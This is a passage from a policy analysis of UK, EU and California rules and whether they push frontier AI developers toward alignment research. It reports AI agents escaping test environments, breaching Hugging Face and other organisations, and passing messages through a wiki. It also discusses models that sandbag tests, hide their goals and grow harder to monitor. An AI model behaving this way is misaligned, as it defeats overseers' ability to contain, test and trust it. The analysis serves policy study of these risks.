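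Contracts can give the bank some control. For important outsourced services, UK regulators expect a bank to secure rights to information and audits, for both itself and the regulators, and to plan how it would leave the supplier. A large bank may get a developer to accept such terms, while a small one probably has to take the standard contract. Many firms also buy access to a model through a cloud company, so the developer may not be a party to the contract. Even with audit rights, few of a bank's auditors would know how to check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because that requires different skills from checking who can open a database.

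Liability terms put even less pressure on the developer. Suppose the bank pays £2 million a year for the model, the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, and bad advice from the model costs the bank £50 million. The developer would pay at most 4% of the loss. It has more to fear from losing the bank as a customer and from other banks hearing why.

The table sets out which demands are likely to reach the developer and what it would have to do to meet them.

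| Demand | Who has a reason to make it | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the model changes | Most regulated customers | Keep old versions running |
| Logs of inputs and outputs | Customers that must explain failures | Ordinary engineering |
| Compensation for errors | Customers with bargaining power | Accept the risk, or charge more for it |
| Fewer invented facts | Nearly every customer | Alignment work |
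| Obedience to the customer's limits | Nearly every customer | Alignment work |
| Evidence that the model doesn't hide its abilities from testers | No single customer | Research without a settled method |
| Evidence that the developer can contain the model during training | No single customer | Research and security work |

### Why one sector's demand may not be enough

Research on detecting deception faces the collective-action problem that Tsoy describes, because each customer gets only a small part of the benefit. If the research costs £20 million and is worth £100,000 to each of a developer's 1,000 business customers, it is worth £100 million in total, but no customer would pay for it alone.

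A sector regulator can solve part of this problem by making the same demand of every firm it regulates. If 150 of the customers are financial firms, the research is worth a total of £15 million to them, which is still less than it costs. The financial regulator would be asking the industry to pay more than it gains, even though the research is worth five times its cost to customers as a whole. These figures are invented, and a larger sector or cheaper research would reverse the result. But a horizontal regulator has an advantage in cases like this because it can count the benefit to everyone, including people who aren't customers.

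Sector regulators could coordinate. The FCA, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the competition authority already meet in a joint forum, though the forum can't make rules and the MHRA isn't a member. Financial firms have also discussed common requirements. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) for October list the need for outside assurance and minimum standards among the issues members had identified with AI suppliers. A shared standard would at least save developers from answering the same question in a different format for each bank.

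Even good contracts give customers little influence over a model they haven't bought. The hack of Hugging Face began in a test at OpenAI, and no British hospital or bank had a contract that covered it.

### Critical third parties in finance

UK financial regulators can also regulate some suppliers directly rather than through a bank. Since January 2025, the Treasury has been able to designate a company as a critical third party if failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system. The regulators can then set and enforce rules for that company, demand information from it and investigate it (HM Treasury, 2024).

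The Treasury took a while to use this power. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The committee's chair was "perplexed at the apparent inertia", according to Computer Weekly. In July the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine.

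Google, Amazon and Microsoft train general-purpose models, but the regime reached companies in their groups because banks run their systems on those companies' computers. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the oversight covers only systemic services for the financial sector, not the firms' wider operations. The regulators therefore have no general power under the regime to ask how Google trains Gemini.

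According to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*, a designated supplier must manage its risks, report certain incidents, share information with financial firms, take part in tests and help customers leave. Five of the six fundamental rules apply mainly to systemic services. The sixth covers all the supplier's services and requires it to be open with regulators and tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know. If a designated company sold banks access to a model and learned of a serious flaw in it, this rule might require the company to disclose the flaw, but it wouldn't require the company to look for flaws.

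Designating a model developer would help with the firms' complaints about sudden updates and missing information. It would be less useful for alignment, because the regime is about disruption, and a model can give customers misleading answers all year without disrupting the service. The regulators might stretch the concept to cover a model that sabotages a payment system, but even then a developer could meet much of its duty by keeping a backup model ready. A Pinsent Masons lawyer says these suppliers are "under oversight, not supervision", so a designated developer would face less scrutiny than an ordinary bank.

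The Bank also expects resilience from important technology providers outside the list, according to the trade association UK Finance. But the FCA says financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers, designated or not, so most of the pressure on suppliers outside the list still has to come through their contracts with those firms.

### Ofcom and the Grok investigations

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Act covers services where users share content with each other, search engines, and services that publish pornography. Some chatbots fit none of these categories and so fall outside the Act.

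In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. Grok's developer, xAI, belonged to the same group as X, but Ofcom was investigating X as a social network. Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. In February the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

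A duty like that would bind any developer that offers its own chatbot to the public. It would give the developer a strong reason to make the model refuse requests for illegal images and to test whether users can get round the refusal. Some of this is alignment work, though a developer can instead filter the output without changing the model. Ofcom would have no more reason than a bank to ask whether the model might sabotage its developer's research.

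The Information Commissioner's Office went further than Ofcom. In February it began investigating xAI as well as X over their use of personal data in connection with Grok. Britain's system is therefore less purely sectoral than its reputation suggests, because the regulator that most directly pursued a model developer was using data protection law, a horizontal law that applies to every industry.

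### Voluntary testing

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, does much of the work on general-purpose models that no regulator does. If the developer agrees, AISI staff test its models, often before release, and tell it what they find so that its engineers can fix any flaws.

Safeguards seem to have improved while AISI has been testing them. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had needed more than seven hours to find a general way past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, compared with ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. The testing probably contributed to this improvement, but the developers had other reasons to improve their safeguards, and two models are a small sample.

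AISI can't insist on any of this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action if AISI and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. A developer confident in its model loses little by letting AISI in. One with something to hide can say that the schedule is too tight, so AISI may get the least access to the models it most needs to examine.

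Voluntary testing does have one advantage over a legal duty, which is that developers can be more open with the tester when the results go to their own engineers first. A developer that knows a bad result could stop its release has a reason to show the tester as little as the law allows. The government would lose some of that openness if it simply turned AISI into an enforcement agency, which may be a good reason to keep the researchers and the enforcers apart.

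### The Alignment Project

AISI also pays for alignment research. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI had by then awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Each grant is worth up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud business also offered researchers computing power.

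This funding is not an incentive created by a rule, so it is not evidence of whether sectoral regulation encourages alignment work. It does pay for research that no single customer would buy, and any developer can use a method that a university team publishes.

A grant is enough to employ a few researchers for a couple of years but not to train a leading model. Most recipients also can't study an unreleased model's internals unless its developer lets them. No UK rule requires developers to use methods the Alignment Project funds. But the duty in the EU's Code to keep up with the state of the art in evaluations could eventually oblige developers to use such methods, so British-funded research might have more legal force in the EU than in the UK.

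The government has since announced much larger sums, but they aren't only for alignment. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement doesn't give the share for testing, which is only part of making a model safer.

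### The case for leaving AI to sector regulators

The best argument for the UK's approach is that its regulators can recognise harm in their industries. The MHRA can ask how often a tool names the wrong drug, and a financial regulator can compare the compensation a model suggests with what customers were owed. A firm has to measure both results. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, observes that a system which performs well in one setting may not in another, which is another reason to test systems close to where they are used.

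Sectoral rules may also produce less generic paperwork. A company with one medical product answers questions about medicine and can skip a form covering every possible use of AI. The developer may benefit less because, although it has no form to file with a regulator, every customer may send it a questionnaire.

Davies and Smakman studied how the UK regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions. They support keeping the existing regulators, but want those regulators and AISI to have new statutory powers and more resources. They warn that a sector regulator becomes less effective when it has to promote innovation or competitiveness as well as safety. UK financial regulators have had such a secondary duty since 2023, so they may hesitate to tell banks to refuse a popular model until its developer has done more research.

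They also conclude that regulators and independent bodies should lead the development of tests, because companies that write their own tests can game them. The UK is fairly well placed to do this, since AISI already develops tests and doesn't sell models. But neither sector regulators nor developers are obliged to use AISI's tests.

However, no UK regulator is responsible for whether a general-purpose model does what its developer intends. If a tool invents drug doses, a hospital can switch it off and the MHRA can take it off the market, but the model behind it will still be available to everyone else. Loss of control is outside every regulator's remit until it harms a patient, customer or user. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. By that standard, developers should be responsible for flaws in the model itself.

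### The argument over a bill

In July 2024 the newly elected Labour government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, it has not introduced a bill.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill on 14 September 2026. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, said that new law should cover the entire AI supply chain, with a single regulator to enforce it. The committee made 20 recommendations. In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, Rijo (2026) highlights the proposed due diligence duties on developers as well as on the businesses that use their systems.

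Such a bill would close the biggest gap in the sectoral design, but it might not lead to much research on deception. The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy. A developer doing due diligence on these would test its model for bias and check where its data came from. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to the alignment problem in November. It proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and listed the lack of safety evidence before release among the gaps. It also acknowledged that most leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, and Google DeepMind is based in London.

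More than 70 members of both Houses want to go much further, and asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill by Sobel to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government said this was not the right approach. Later that month the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

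The government's reply to the human rights committee, due on 14 November, came on 20 November and stressed the continuing role of the existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, campaigners complained that the government hadn't replied, so they probably wrote the letter before 20 November.

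By 30 November Burnham sounded much more alarmed. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reported that AISI's leaders had just written to him that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developer intends. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. Under it, AI would do what people want, people would be able to tell when it was going wrong and step in, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how developers managed the risks.

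These horizontal commitments concern developers and would cover the subjects that British hospitals and banks have no reason to raise. But Burnham wants international principles before a UK bill, and is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. Business Quarter reported that Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner, but gave no date for legislation. In the meantime, the government is offering developers AISI's help with independent evaluations, which they are free to decline.

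## Who checks the developers and what a failure costs them

In Britain, a developer that declines AISI's help faces no penalty. The EU and California can fine developers for breaking their frontier AI rules, but the threat of a fine only affects a company's research if the company thinks someone might discover a violation.

### When a fine is worth avoiding

A developer that cares only about money will do the work behind a rule, instead of just documenting it, if:

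p × F + L > C

Here p is the chance that the regulator detects the failure, F is the penalty, L is the loss of sales and reputation the developer expects from the failure, and C is the extra cost of doing the work. A developer that skips the work will usually still write the document, so p is the chance that an official realizes the work wasn't done, which is lower than the chance that an official notices a missing report.

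The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the EU's maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, the table compares this fine with the penalties for one violation of California's SB 53 and for breaking Britain's Online Safety Act.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of revenue | Expected penalty with a 5% chance of detection |
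|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | $75 million |
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | $50,000 |
| UK Online Safety Act | $5 billion | 10% | $250 million |

Suppose it would cost $100 million to test properly whether a model can evade its monitor. If a developer considered only the fine, the EU would need a 6.7% chance of detection to make the work worthwhile. California would have to prove a hundred violations, even if it were certain to catch them all. Ofcom would need only a 2% chance, but the Online Safety Act doesn't require this work, so skipping it carries no penalty. Other UK regulators mostly fine the developer's customers, whose contracts usually pass little of the cost back to the developer.

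The EU's actual fines will probably be well below the maximum. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider the infringement's seriousness and duration. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum also favours fast-growing companies because it is based on the previous year's turnover. A developer whose revenue has just doubled to $50 billion would pay at most $750 million. For a developer with revenue of €100 million, the alternative maximum of €15 million is 15% of a year's revenue.

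Losing access to the European market could cost more than any fine. If a fifth of the developer's revenue comes from the EU, three months without sales there would cost it $2.5 billion. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if the matter is urgent and it has made a preliminary finding of infringement. But developers know the Commission will be reluctant to do this, because it would also hurt every European business that had built a product on the model.

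### Failures that nobody can recognise

The size of the fine doesn't matter if p, the chance that a failure is detected, is zero. A late report is obvious, and if a model breaks into a company's systems, the company can often tell that something is wrong. But if a model deliberately does badly on a test, the official who reads the score and the developer may both have no way to know. Customers don't see the failure either, so L, the business the developer loses, is also close to zero. Both reasons to do the research are therefore weakest for the failures that most need it.

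Mistakes by officials weaken the incentive further. Suppose they fine 5% of developers that skipped the work, but also 3% of those that did it, because they can't reliably tell good research from bad. Doing the work then lowers the chance of a fine by only two percentage points. At the EU's maximum fine, that saves the developer an expected $30 million, compared with $75 million if officials never fined developers that did the work.

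The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information as for neglecting a safety duty. If the AI Office had a 60% chance of noticing an incomplete answer and a 5% chance of noticing missing research, the expected fine would be $900 million for the incomplete answer and $75 million for the missing research. A company trying to reduce its expected fines would therefore hire lawyers before researchers.

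But the AI Office can use the same penalty to encourage research by asking precise questions. For example, it could ask whether a developer has tested its monitor against a model that was trying to evade it. A false "yes" would be a clear violation, and officials could check the answer against the company's records. If the developer truthfully answered "no", officials would know what to ask next. If the office instead asked the company to describe its approach to monitoring, the answer would probably be longer and carry much less risk of a penalty.

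### The people available to do the checking

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had given the European Parliament a slightly higher figure, saying that over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff were in its AI safety unit and that most of the unit had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in that unit and the regulation and compliance unit combined.

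Even if only 15 developers have systemic-risk models, the top of the range the Code's drafters assumed, 36 people is between two and three per developer. Suppose each developer releases four such models a year, and the unit can examine three of the 60 in depth. If it picks them at random, each model has a 5% chance of a thorough examination, and the examiners could still miss a flaw. For a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover that hadn't done the work, each additional model the unit could examine would raise the expected fine by up to $25 million. Hiring evaluators may therefore be a cheaper way to strengthen the law than raising the maximum fine.

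The European Commission expects about 40 enforcement posts over 2027, if the budget allows, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). It is seeking specialists in alignment and in interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), as well as lawyers and paralegals. The first contract lasts one year, extensions can bring the total to six, and applicants must be EU citizens. The field is small, and the citizenship rule excludes most of its American and British researchers. Those who are eligible can probably earn far more at a developer. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described earlier trouble filling senior posts, including lead scientific adviser. The office has since given that post to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

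The EU AI Office can also draw on outside experts. A panel of 60 supports its enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the office can appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Before appointing them, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a reasonable precaution, but many of the best-qualified people will have had such contracts, because developers are the main customers for this kind of testing. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls the office significantly underresourced and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

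California's attorney general has plenty of experience suing large companies, but SB 53 didn't create a team to test models. The office can hire experts for a lawsuit and obtain documents once it has sued, but it must first suspect a particular violation. Other laws can add to a developer's costs. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the breach of Hugging Face, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission has reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

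In Britain, AISI can test a model for sabotage but can't penalize its developer, while Ofcom and the financial regulators can impose large fines but have few staff who could run such a test. Under a fully sectoral design, every regulator would need its own evaluators or have to borrow them from a body like AISI. A horizontal regulator can put the specialists in one team, which is an advantage while they are so scarce.

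### The EU's first requests

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Mätzler reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 developers received these requests. The requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the office, and the Commission didn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. A developer that kept talking to officials could therefore postpone formal questions, at least for a while.

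In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents used an Austrian wiki to exchange messages. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but a Commission spokesman wouldn't say when the report had arrived. He said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company will do next. He also said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

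OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests in October about the summer's escapes from test environments, in which OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face and Anthropic's had breached three other organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. They also exposed the companies to fines for incomplete or misleading replies, which don't apply to documents a company volunteers.

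*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked for more information: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The question about monitoring may be the most important one for alignment research. As Martino Lena points out, OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-6 Astra that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, but said it wouldn't accept a further decline in monitoring. It treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, although alignment is harder to demonstrate than a working monitor. If the AI Office keeps asking for evidence, OpenAI will have a reason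 to restore readable reasoning or find a better way to show that the model is aligned, but accepting a general explanation would only produce more paperwork.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's sources. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

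An investigation may not lead to a quick fine. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. Under the AI Act, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times, and the managers who skipped the work may have left.

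A settlement could come sooner and do more for research. If a developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. For example, a developer could commit to testing its containment against its strongest model every three months, using methods chosen by an outside evaluator. The AI Office could check that far more easily than judge an entire research programme. Christoph warns that if the first such talks produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office doesn't want a confrontation.

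### Whether the Act covers a failure during testing

The Commission may not have the power to penalize the summer's breaches. The EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, as quoted by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Recital 25 confirms that the exemption includes work aimed at a commercial product.

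Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises both sides of the dispute from a Euronews report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. Scannell calls it a stretch to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official accepts that the office won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but says it can do so if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

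Scannell has the better reading of the exemption. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, not accidental escapes. The Commission may do better to treat a breach as evidence about the developer's other models. If a company can't contain a model in its own test environment, officials can reasonably ask whether its security and risk assessment are good enough for the models it already sells, which the Act covers. Bloomberg's sources described a broader theory, that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

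The dispute matters because developers do much of their alignment work before release. Even on Scannell's reading, the Act indirectly influences that work, because a developer that wants to sell a systemic-risk model in the EU must later show the AI Office how it tested the model. That influence disappears if the developer never releases the model. On that reading, a developer could use a powerful model internally for a year, to write code or do research, without having to justify the risk to the EU.

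The exemption also has a good purpose. Researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people so they can test ways of detecting deception. If every such model needed a risk assessment and a report, they would run fewer experiments. But a broad exemption also covers careless tests of the company's strongest model.

The Commission's narrower approach, penalizing only escapes that affect the EU, can discourage developers from testing their models. Suppose a demanding hacking test has a 2% chance of leading to an escape and a $1.5 billion fine, an expected cost of $30 million. Better containment costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 0.2%, which lowers the expected fine to $3 million. A developer that runs the test will pay for containment, but it can avoid both the containment cost and the expected fine, $13 million in total, by not running the test. A penalty for escapes works best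 alongside a duty to test. The Code imposes that duty for models on their way to the European market. For a model the company keeps to itself, the Commission's reading would penalize an escape that affects the EU without requiring the company to test what the model can do.

Apollo Research makes a case for closing this gap by reading the Act to apply once a company deploys an AI system internally, or once people in the EU use the system's output, even if the company hasn't released it. Early experiments would still be exempt, but a model that writes a company's code every day would not. This threshold fits the risk better than the release date, because a model with access to a company's systems can do damage whether or not it is for sale. The European courts haven't yet decided whether this reading is correct.

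### Taking the developer's word for it

Even where the Act clearly applies, the AI Office mostly relies on what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

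Computing power is easier to check than test results, because officials can compare a developer's figure with its hardware and electricity use. Test results depend on choices that a table of scores may not show. Martino Lena gives an example from tests of GPT-6 Astra's abilities, in which OpenAI counted refusals of dangerous requests as successes because it assumed the model could have helped. This is cautious because it overstates the danger, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a safer-looking score for a similar model. Developers also interpret their own promises, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

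The Commission has the legal power to check these declarations. Its implementing regulation allows it to require access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including the same access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off logging that would record what officials do with the model, which stops the company from training its next model on the test questions. With enough evaluators, the office could repeat a developer's most important experiment instead of relying on the developer's report of it.

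For now, most independent testing depends on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic didn't give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Martino Lena argues that either decision could have been made in good faith, but that safety shouldn't depend on that. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading developers. Such a team could notice that researchers had dropped an awkward experiment, which a visitor who saw only the finished report would probably miss. The team would also need safeguards against becoming too friendly with its hosts, a familiar problem for inspectors who work in one company for years.

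When a developer chooses its own evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be tactful, because the developer can choose somebody else next time. Outside evaluation is still worth having, especially when evaluators can publish criticism, as METR did in its review of Anthropic. But if a regulator chose the evaluator and the developer paid, the evaluator would have less to lose by reporting a bad result.

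### Employees who speak up

Employees know things that officials and evaluators can't easily discover, such as which test the company cancelled and why. Suppose the AI Office has a 5% chance of finding a hidden failure on its own, and an employee has a separate 10% chance of reporting it. The combined chance of detection is 14.5%, which raises the expected fine, at the EU's maximum, from $75 million to about $218 million. If fear halves the chance of a report, the expected fine falls to about $146 million.

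When its powers took effect, the AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers, with a separate channel for downstream firms that want to report the developer of a model they use. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. An employee in California may still hesitate to write to Brussels, because if only four people knew that a test had been cancelled, the company could work out who reported it.

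This worry became more concrete in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said it fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

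The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

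It isn't clear from the public accounts who is right. A developer has to protect some information, since a leaked description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker, and it may have to dismiss someone who shares such information carelessly. But colleagues who can't see the evidence may conclude that it is safer to tell an evaluator less, which would make outside evaluation less useful even if OpenAI's account is correct.

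SB 53's whistleblower protections might not help in a case like this, because they don't cover reports to an outside evaluator. A researcher who tells the attorney general about a dangerous flaw may therefore have more protection than one who tells the evaluator the company asked to find it. Legislators could fix this by protecting honest answers to an evaluator's questions, within agreed rules on confidentiality. This would cost far less than hiring another 40 officials.

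## What developers disclose about their safety work

Most people outside a developer never hear from its employees or see the answers it sends the AI Office, so they have to rely on what it chooses to publish to judge whether a law changed its alignment work. Outsiders would most need to know what developers did before the rules applied and what they spend, but developers publish much less about this than about their current safeguards, which they describe at length.

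### What developers did without a law

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares safety policies that developers mostly wrote before any law required them. Developers said they would halt development if a worrying ability appeared before they had safeguards for it. They also planned to test models on a timetable without underestimating their abilities, set up some internal and outside oversight, and update their policies periodically.

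The EU's Code of Practice requires much of this too, so a developer could satisfy a good part of the Code by describing what it already did. If a company promises in its 2026 safety framework to test before release, the promise alone doesn't show that the EU caused the testing.

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported its progress on commitments it had made at government summits in Bletchley and Seoul. It dated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to December 2023, more than a year and a half before the Commission published the Code.

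Even then, developers faced some legal pressure. EU legislators had been working on the AI Act since 2021, and a company that expects a law may write its own rules early, either to prepare or to persuade legislators that the law is unnecessary. The early policies are also better evidence of what developers promised than of how rigorously they tested.

### Staff, money and computing power

A developer's alignment budget would be more informative than its safety policy, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to publish regular, comparable figures for the staff, money or computing power they devote to alignment. Google and Meta report research spending as a single total that covers far more than AI.

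The best-known figure comes from 2023, when OpenAI promised a new team working on the alignment of AI smarter than people 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. It dissolved the team in 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. Nobody outside the company could have checked whether the team was receiving it, because OpenAI published no accounts of its computing power.

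*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and shifted resources towards safety. If no amount is given, such a shift could mean twenty researchers for a month or a fifth of the company's computing power for a year.

Published figures would also need a shared definition of safety work. One company might count its security engineers and lawyers as safety staff, while another counts only people who study how models behave. A researcher who teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably could reasonably be counted under either safety or product development.

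Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public looked like a chance to learn more about its safety work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages on risks in the roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also said that models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

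These are unusually frank statements for a company seeking investors, but they don't show how much it spends on safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main takeaways from the filing. They include $131 billion in hand and commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, but no figure for safety spending or for the cost of complying with AI laws. Mowshowitz writes mostly about AI safety and would probably have mentioned such a figure, though one could still be somewhere in the 300 pages. US accounting rules require a company to report its research spending, but not to separate safety from the rest. If Anthropic spent 1% of its computing commitments on alignment research, it would spend about $8 billion.

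Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it sounds like a normal company. If so, the filing may understate the work. A developer has reason to tell investors that its fifty researchers improve the product and to tell a regulator that the same people reduce risk.

Securities law also has a weakness as a source of alignment work, because a company can protect itself by naming a risk without reducing it. Investors can't easily complain later that nobody warned them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else.

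### OpenAI's explanations for its safeguards

OpenAI published several accounts of its safety work in 2026, and they changed a good deal over the year. In May, it introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. According to OpenAI, the new document depends on the laws' computing thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework doesn't and may define catastrophic risk differently.

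Writing the second framework was mostly paperwork, but it could still have consequences because California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. If the state can enforce only that legal document, OpenAI can keep its more ambitious promises in the first framework and revise them at little risk.

On 31 July, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, OpenAI described its preparations in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). It said it had strengthened its approach in line with the EU's rules, but that it had followed most of the practices it listed "for years", such as testing models before release and inviting outside experts to attack them. It named no alignment research project that it had started because of the Code. OpenAI may have started one without mentioning it, since a company that wants credit for acting early has little reason to say that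 a law made it do something new.

The explanation was quite different in August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for new safeguards: the breach of Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's Astra model might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities. OpenAI announced more secure research environments, more monitoring of models' written reasoning and more alignment research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI was restricting network access and permissions and rewriting its safety framework.

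In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models again, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, and its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and investigations of misalignment incidents.

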